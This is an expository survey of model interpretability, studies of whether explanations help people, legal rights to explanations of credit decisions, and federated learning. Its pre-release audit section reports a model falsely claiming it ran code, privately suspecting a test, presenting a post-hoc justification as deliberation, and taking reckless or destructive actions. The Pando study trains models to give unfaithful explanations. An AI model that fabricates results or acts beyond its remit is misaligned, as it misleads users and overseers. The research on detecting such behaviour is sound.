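Researchers can study a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the activations the text produces. For example, researchers might collect activations for true and false statements and train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

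A probe can find only what researchers decide to look for. A feature dictionary, usually learned by a network called a sparse autoencoder, starts without a list of properties. It approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a collection of many thousands:

activations ≈ a₁ × pattern 1 + a₂ × pattern 2 + …, with most of the a's equal to zero

People or language models then name each pattern, or "feature", by reading the texts where it is strongest. The name may be wrong, and the sum of the features leaves out part of the original activations.

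Circuit tracing examines how such features affect one another. Researchers replace parts of the network with an approximation built from features, calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones, and draw a diagram of the main routes from prompt to answer. Because the diagram describes the approximation, they must check it by changing features in the real network. Transformers trained with few connections are easier to trace, but most deployed models are not trained this way.

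### Pando: rules planted in models

An auditor who reaches the right conclusion with a tool that examines a model's internals might have reached it just by questioning the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of the tool from that of the questioning. They trained small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using rules they had chosen, so they knew the correct explanation of every decision.

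Each case had ten named fields. In a scenario about breaking a safety policy, the fields included the level of oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk. The rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. The researchers trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B for each combination of three scenarios, four tree depths and three kinds of explanation, or 720 models in total. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of test cases.

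The kinds of explanation differed in what the model learned to write after its decision:

- *Faithful*: it gave the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight is low and risk is above 70".
- *Unfaithful*: it gave a reason based on a different rule, which used none of the same fields.
- *Absent*: it learned only to answer yes or no. If asked for a reason, it usually produced nothing useful.

GPT-5.1 then guessed the rule from ten of a model's decisions and either the model's stated reasons for them or the output of one internal tool. GPT-4.1 applied the guessed rule to the remaining 90 cases. The score was the share of those cases in which the guessed rule gave the same decision as the model.

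### The limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the model's stated reason, W the tool's output and Y the model's decision on a new case X. Then

0 ≤ best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information that W gives about Y to someone who already has D, V and X (the conditional mutual information). On the scale used here, learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69. If I is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the stated reason already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and the tool cannot help at all.

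The limit applies to an ideal analyst, who uses all the available information perfectly. A real analyst can do worse with a tool than without one if the output is confusing, but can also do better if the tool merely points out something the analyst had overlooked in the ten decisions.

### Which methods helped

The table shows average accuracy on the remaining cases. A margin of error of about two percentage points applies to each figure.

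| Given to the analyst besides ten decisions | Absent explanations | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Feature dictionary | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

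When the model's explanations were faithful, they were at least as useful as any tool for examining its internals. They might have been more useful if the researchers had not cut each one off after ten tokens, too few to state a reason with several conditions. When the explanations were unfaithful, reading them made the analyst slightly less accurate on average.

Gradients and RelP, both forms of feature attribution, helped. RelP passes the decision score back through the network using modified rules. The feature dictionary, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which converts activations midway through the network into the words they would predict) did not reliably improve on the ten decisions alone.

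RelP was better at identifying fields than its accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields in each guessed rule with F1, which is 100% when the guess names every relevant field and no others. The average F1 was 61.6% without explanations and 78.4% with RelP. But to get the rule right, the analyst also needs the cut-off for each question, such as whether "high risk" means above 70 or above 80. A complete tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten cases cannot reach them all. At that depth, RelP raised F1 by almost 23 points but accuracy by less than four.

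To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers examined the tools' scores for five of the fields in 80 models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for gradients and only 2% for the logit lens. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the prompt mentioned a car's colour, for example, whether or not the colour affected the decision.

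The researchers also had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to improve the analyst. It tested 78 variants and gained only one or two percentage points over RelP.

These gains may overstate what internal access adds. Without internal access, a conventional program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. This is close to RelP in the unfaithful condition and slightly better than gradients in two of the three conditions. The program had an advantage over a real auditor because it was told that the rule was a tree. Still, its success means that GPT-5.1 missed information in the ten decisions, and some of RelP's benefit may have come from making up for this. The main comparison also never gave the analyst stated reasons and a tool's output together, so it does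 not measure how much a tool adds to a faithful explanation.

Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing may work better for other uses than these results suggest. Zhong and colleagues used ready-made dictionaries for Gemma, which probably contained no feature for a rule the researchers added later. The models were also small. An auditor of a real system may want to detect something broader than a rule about named fields, such as whether the model represents a statement as false.

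### Interpretability in assessments before release

Anthropic analysed the internals of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before releasing them in September 2026. It used a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at one token in a sentence or phrase. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts along with these descriptions and looked for places where the activations seemed to differ from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed.

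In one coding session, the model wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone proved that the result was false. The descriptions added evidence that the model internally represented the result as made up, which would mean it was not an honest mistake.

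Another case is harder to check. Over many simulated months, the model gave sensible support to a user who had become dependent on it. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a graded exercise, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief passage about whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test. This fits the descriptions but doesn't confirm that they were accurate for the earlier conversations.

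In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested that it had decided before it began reasoning. If the descriptions were right, someone who read the chain of thought would have mistaken a justification for deliberation.

Anthropic included this work in its discussion of how far to trust the rest of its alignment assessment, which relied mostly on the model's behaviour. It concluded that the patterns resembled those in earlier models and were not signs of significant misalignment. In June, Anthropic had used interpretability similarly for Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It wrote that its analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which again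 has a section on internal analysis.

The September card gives no figure for how much of the model's behaviour the internal analysis accounted for, and one can't be calculated from the findings. The investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the patterns may be much rarer or different in ordinary use. The activations came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released. A neural network wrote the descriptions, so they can be unfaithful too.

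Anthropic could estimate what the tool contributes by using the kind of control Zhong and colleagues used. One investigator would receive a random sample of transcripts, and another would receive the same transcripts with the descriptions. Both would predict what the model does in new situations, and the difference in their accuracy would measure how much the descriptions added.

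## Do explanations help the people who rely on a model?

An explanation can describe a model correctly without changing what its reader does. Researchers test whether explanations make a difference by showing people the same predictions with and without them. An explanation might help people make better decisions with the model, notice when it is wrong, predict what it will do, or debug it. It may help with one of these tasks but not the others.

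### Readable models and unusual apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone who had the model saw the same facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same prediction. The presentation varied only in whether the model used two features or eight and whether its weights were visible. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

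People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. A formula too long to work out in your head may distract more than it helps.

Understanding the model didn't help people use it. People given the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those given the opaque eight-feature one, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better to accept its predictions. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

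The likely cause was too much information. In a later experiment, people who estimated the prices before seeing the model were better at correcting its mistakes. In another, telling people that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of the clear model. A lender that shows its staff a model's curves might therefore also flag applicants with rare combinations of features.

Interpretable models therefore have to pass the same test as post-hoc explanations. Experts found the asthma score in the pneumonia model because they studied the whole model without time pressure. Someone who uses a model to judge one case after another may not catch its errors, even if they can read the model.

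### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong predictions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong predictions that people accept. If a model makes ten wrong predictions and a doctor accepts eight of them, her over-reliance is 80%. Under-reliance means rejecting correct predictions.

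Expertise reduces over-reliance but does not prevent it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

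People hope that explanations will expose a model's bad reasoning before anyone acts on it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed the causes of patients' respiratory failure. Some of the predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays, which for that model highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density.

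| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without a model |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved the clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even with a 7.2-point gain the clinicians would have done better without a model. The heat maps did show where the models went wrong, so the clinicians probably had trouble recognising what the maps meant.

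### Explanations that persuade

Earlier studies had often found that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model and its explanations 75%. Anything that made those people defer to the model more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanations.

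Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When the words behind the prediction were highlighted, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence in the other two tasks either.

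These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there without help.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a preregistered experiment. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice. Others also saw a written explanation and the separate advice based on the photographs and on the specifications. This extra information raised the share of correct advice people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%.

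The advice was right 75% of the time, so these figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, but people who always followed the advice would have reached 75%. Overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If accepting wrong advice is more than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting right advice, the extra information does more harm than good. In medicine, where the wrong advice may be to send a sick patient home, the ratio can easily be higher than that.

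Part of the effect arose because participants followed the advice more when they saw that the photographs and the specifications agreed. Seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Agreement was no reason to trust the advice more, because the researchers had made it equally accurate in both cases.

Experiments that include only correct advice cannot detect this problem. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a gain from explained advice, but all the advice in it was correct.

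### Reasoning traces and details of the algorithm

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how a language model's explanations affect people's trust in its answers. High school graduates saw answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answer. The third column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

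| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The firmest result from Palod and colleagues is that reasoning traces made people accept more of the right answers. Traces left the acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, and with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Traces also led to as many correct judgements as two-sided arguments did. These data don't support the paper's conclusions that traces make people trust wrong answers more and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Two-sided arguments look promising, but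 they need a larger trial.

Readers may also judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the final answer. Those who agreed were less likely to notice the errors.

The largest of the recent experiments was about people judged by a model. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine they were applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions. One group saw an overview of the data available to the algorithm. The others saw which features mattered, a mixture of the two, or the mixture plus the exact rule.

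People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident about challenging it, but their judgements were worse on average. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule was sensible. The overview of the data was the best explanation on average and helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but it made them worse at spotting incorrect data. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any explanation was better than none.

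### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had a model's prediction and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the prediction alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the beer-review experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, 0.09 would be about half a percentage point.

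Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that excluded participants after assigning them to groups, but 0.05 in studies with a low risk, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples did not differ significantly in their effects. An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, is consistent with these results. The neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad heat maps. The improvement from adding the heat maps was not significant.

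Explanations can help on some tasks even if their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations could help even when the model was wrong. When people reading radiology reports had made a mistake and so had the model, seeing the model's explanation moved them towards the right answer. Perhaps this was because the evidence was in the report, where they could check it.

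### Checking an answer cheaply

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is often a choice to save effort. A person can solve the problem alone, check the model's answer, or accept it without checking. If checking takes as much work as solving, many people will accept the answer. For example, an explanation that lists the calories of each ingredient in a photographed meal leaves the reader guessing almost as much as before.

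Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on a simulated AI system that suggested the exit. For half of the 340 participants in the first study, a highlighted line also showed the route, and when the suggestion was wrong the line crossed a wall. The line made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy, because following a line was far easier than searching for the way out. In a second study, people given the same route as written directions over-relied more than those who saw the line. In another study, over-reliance fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

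*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, such as trivia questions with supporting text, people and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did so even without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, so this is weaker evidence than the maze experiments, which directly varied how much effort checking took.

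Checking how a model made a prediction is different from checking whether the prediction is right. A judge can confirm in seconds that the three-rule list from Florida predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man, but she can't learn from it whether police will arrest him. She can't learn this from a SHAP value either, however faithful it is to the model. Many of the decisions people most want explained, including parole and credit decisions, depend on forecasts that nobody can check at the time.

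### Learning from outcomes

People might instead learn over many cases when to distrust a model, if they find out what happened. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, comparing people working with a model to whichever did better alone, the people or the model. When participants had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it did better by 0.3, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

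Only ten of the studies gave such feedback, and none assigned it at random, so the difference may have other causes. Feedback also has to cover the right cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the actual prices of ten apartments during training, but they chose representative apartments, so the prices would have taught people little about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In practice, a radiologist may see a biopsy result within days, but a lender waits years to learn about a default and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

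### Debugging and everyday use

Explanations should be more useful to developers, who have time to check what an explanation suggests, as with the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Controlled evidence is scarcer. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. They were right 54.8% of the time even when the explanations were random, so a success rate slightly above half in such a test is little evidence that explanations help. The number of features shown made no detectable difference. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

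Users may not use explanations as designers intend. Bansal and colleagues read a sample of participants' accounts of how they had worked. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had checked the model's reasoning, while 9% said they had used the highlighted words to skim the text faster.

Clinicians seem to want evidence that they can weigh themselves. Mishra and colleagues cite research on diagnostic systems in which clinicians accepted a model's individual findings from images more readily than its overall conclusion, and asked to see the evidence from each source. The review of medical imaging describes a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM heat maps as understandable and trustworthy. Such ratings are a poor guide to whether a hospital should adopt a tool. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, 70% of participants who saw explanations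 written by experts found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, yet the first group's decisions were no more accurate.

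## What explanation does the law require, and can current methods supply it?

Explanations do little on average to help people judge a model's predictions, but someone refused a loan needs one for a different purpose. She has to work out whether the lender made a mistake, whether to challenge the decision and what to change before applying again. The European Union and the United States both give her a right to some of the information she needs, but that information differs between them.

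### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Under Article 22, as the EU's Court of Justice has applied it, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

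These rules can apply to a company that only calculates scores and leaves the decision to its client. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

Legal scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, since that phrase appears only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR does give people this right.

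### The Dun & Bradstreet case

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

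An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had told CK too little. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It also included scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her.

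The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The Court suggested that, for a score like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the choice of method to the Austrian judges.

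The explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account that does not match the model should fail the test. But the Court did not say how closely the two must match, so it is unclear whether a SHAP summary that misses a fifth of the variation in a model's predictions would be acceptable.

### Explaining a decision without disclosing the model

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more. In EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can qualify. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret.

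The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

The person therefore receives an explanation of the decision, while a regulator or judge may examine the model. CK needs to know why the operator refused her, and a formula would not give her the reason in a usable form. Checking that the explanation is true requires the formula or the scores of many other people, whose privacy the GDPR also protects. An authority can see both without publishing either. But this works only if somebody brings a case and the authority has enough expertise to judge it. The Court's judgment came more than five years after CK won her first ruling.

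### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, and the European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

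COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's briefing, lists creditworthiness assessment among the Annex III uses. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whom a bank employee refused after considering a score along with other evidence. The research programme AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 adds nothing where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation.

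The required content also differs, because the bank must explain what part the system played and what the decision was based on. It might be able to do this without explaining how the model calculated the score. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should apply here too. BEUC wants guidelines under which companies would offer explanations without being asked and give reasons whenever they decline.

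It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (which Article 86 does not cover). It did not postpone Article 86 itself. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 except for a list of provisions that does not include Article 86.

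On paper, then, the right already exists. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system has that legal status before December 2027. The Omnibus also spares the operators of systems already on the market by the postponed date, unless the design later changes significantly. Every credit model in use today is in that position. If the exemption extends to Article 86, as its wording suggests, a private bank that never redesigns its model might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

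An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed companies' duties and deliberately left this remedy unchanged. The Omnibus does not settle the question, so for now she has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated. Enforcement of the AI Act is also incomplete. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

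### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits.

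The official commentary on the regulation requires the lender's reasons to be factors it actually scored, and to include every principal one. The lender can choose them by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. It does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have led to approval.

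The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in a 2022 circular. It stated that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau told lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it was not the real one. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should confirm the status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give reasons comes from the regulation itself, which has no exception for complex models, so it does not depend on either circular.

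### One refusal and three possible notices

Suppose that a lender refuses anyone with more than 50 risk points. An applicant has a short credit history and has borrowed nearly as much on her cards as her limits allow. The lender is considering two models, which both give her 75 points:

| Applicant | Additive model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary history and balances | 20 | 20 |
| Short history, ordinary balances | 55 | 45 |
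| Ordinary history, high balances | 40 | 30 |
| Short history and high balances | 75 | 75 |

The additive model adds 35 points for her short history and 20 for her balances. If we apply SHAP to the black box, with the ordinary applicant as the baseline, it gives the same values. Both notices would therefore list a short credit history first and high card balances second.

If the additive model's notice includes the points, the applicant can work out that paying off her cards would leave her with 55 points, still too many for approval. The same calculation using the SHAP values also gives 55, but the black box would actually give her 45 points and approve the loan. She might therefore give up on a loan she could get. A counterfactual notice for the black box would give her the information she needs: "We would have approved this application if your card balances had been ordinary."

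For the American notice, the additive model is the safest choice, because its reasons are the terms it adds up to calculate the score. SHAP can produce an acceptable list, but it depends on the baseline. If the lender compares her with an approved applicant who also has a short history, her balances account for all 30 points of the difference and her history for none. A lender could choose the baseline that keeps an awkward reason out of the notice. With conditional SHAP values, the list could even include a feature that the model does not use. The counterfactual alone is probably not enough, because it omits her credit history, which a court could well consider a principal reason.

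Under the GDPR, the counterfactual comes closest to what the CJEU suggested, but the lender would also have to make clear that it used her credit history. The additive model's points would work well here because there are only two factors. If a model has 40 curves, sending all of them would resemble the complex formula that the Court considered insufficient. SHAP values show which data mattered, but the black box did not add 35 points for any factor, so it is debatable whether the values describe the procedure "actually applied". None of the three notices would satisfy Article 86 if an employee made the final decision, because they leave out what the employee did with the score.

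A lender that keeps a black-box model could combine a ranked list of reasons with a counterfactual, and run the model on the changed application before sending the notice. Even a correct counterfactual does not guarantee approval, since the lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

### Should some decisions require an interpretable model?

None of these rules bans black boxes. Rudin's proposal would ban them for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Credit is a good candidate, because lenders must already give applicants reasons, an additive model supplies those reasons exactly, and an EBM predicted default on FICO's data almost as well as the best black box. Lenders would not have to publish their models, since they could let the regulator read them and still keep them secret from competitors.

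The proposal would be hard to enforce. A lender that wanted to keep its black box could compare it with a weak interpretable model. On the customer churn data, for example, using a linear model instead of an EBM for the comparison would have made the loss in performance look more than ten times as large. Regulators would have to specify which methods to try, how much effort to put into each and what difference is small enough to ignore. They would also have to update these rules as black boxes improve.

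Lenders also have a commercial objection to including exact points in every notice. Each one reveals the height of a curve at one value, so a competitor who collected enough notices could reconstruct the model. Listing reasons without points reveals less of the model but gives applicants less information.

A more basic objection is that a readable model can still be unfair or wrong. People who could read the apartment-price model were worse at correcting its largest mistake. Some legal scholars would rather have outsiders audit a system's inputs and outputs, which doesn't require a readable model. An audit might show that a lender refuses one group more often than another with similar finances, but it would not explain why the lender refused a particular applicant, so it cannot replace the notice.

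Where an interpretable model is less accurate, a ban would also harm some applicants, because the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid or lend to more people who cannot repay. Rudin's weaker alternative, a duty to report how accurate interpretable methods are, avoids this harm, and regulators could use the reports to see where a ban would do little harm. Lenders could start by testing these methods on their existing records, although those records show repayment only for the applicants they accepted.

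## How can a model be trained without gathering the data in one place?

Every model discussed so far learned from records already gathered in one place. A bank can gather its loan files easily because it owns them. But a hospital that wants to predict a rare complication may see only a few cases a year, and most of the records it could learn from are on other hospitals' computers.

### What central collection offers and what it risks

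Pooling records gives a model more cases and a wider variety of them. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model trained at a single hospital tends to learn that hospital's quirks, such as how it calibrates its scanners, and then raises more false alarms at other hospitals. Pooling also keeps training simple, because the training program can use any record at any step.

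Pooling data also lets people inspect it as a whole. An analyst who has all the records may notice that one hospital enters weights in pounds and the others in kilograms. If each hospital sees only its own records, every column may look normal, and the model can end up trained on mixed units.

The most obvious risk is a breach. Tahir, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* that transferring records to a central store creates new opportunities for one. Deleting names helps only partly. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) warn in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that an "anonymised" dataset can still put people's privacy at risk when it is combined with other data.

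The law often rules out pooling data before anyone weighs the risks. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) list privacy law, national rules on data and intellectual property among the reasons hospitals and financial firms cannot share their data. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Boutros (2026) adds cost to these reasons and notes that much of biomedicine has no large central datasets.

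Whoever holds the pooled data can train new models on it and decide who may use those models. Shi and colleagues observe that a developer normally decides only once which sources to include, and can do little to remove a source's influence after training.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues, who worked at Google, proposed leaving the data where they are and called this federated learning. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

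1. A server picks some of the data holders, called clients, and sends each a copy of the current model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own records, often going through them several times.
3. Each client sends back its new weights but keeps its records.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of records. The result is the model for the next round.

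If client k has n_k of the n records and returns a weight of w_k, then

new weight = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Take a model with a single weight and two hospitals. The first has 100 records and returns a weight of 2.0. The second has 300 records and returns 1.0. The server calculates

(100/400) × 2.0 + (300/400) × 1.0 = 1.25

A plain average would be 1.5, which would give each record at the small hospital three times the weight of a record at the large one.

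If each hospital takes only one training step, using all its records, the result is exactly the same as one step on the pooled data. Suppose the weight was 0.5 at the start of the round, so the first hospital raised it by 1.5 and the second by 0.5. A step on all 400 records would raise it by the average over those records, which is 0.75, taking it from 0.5 to 1.25 again.

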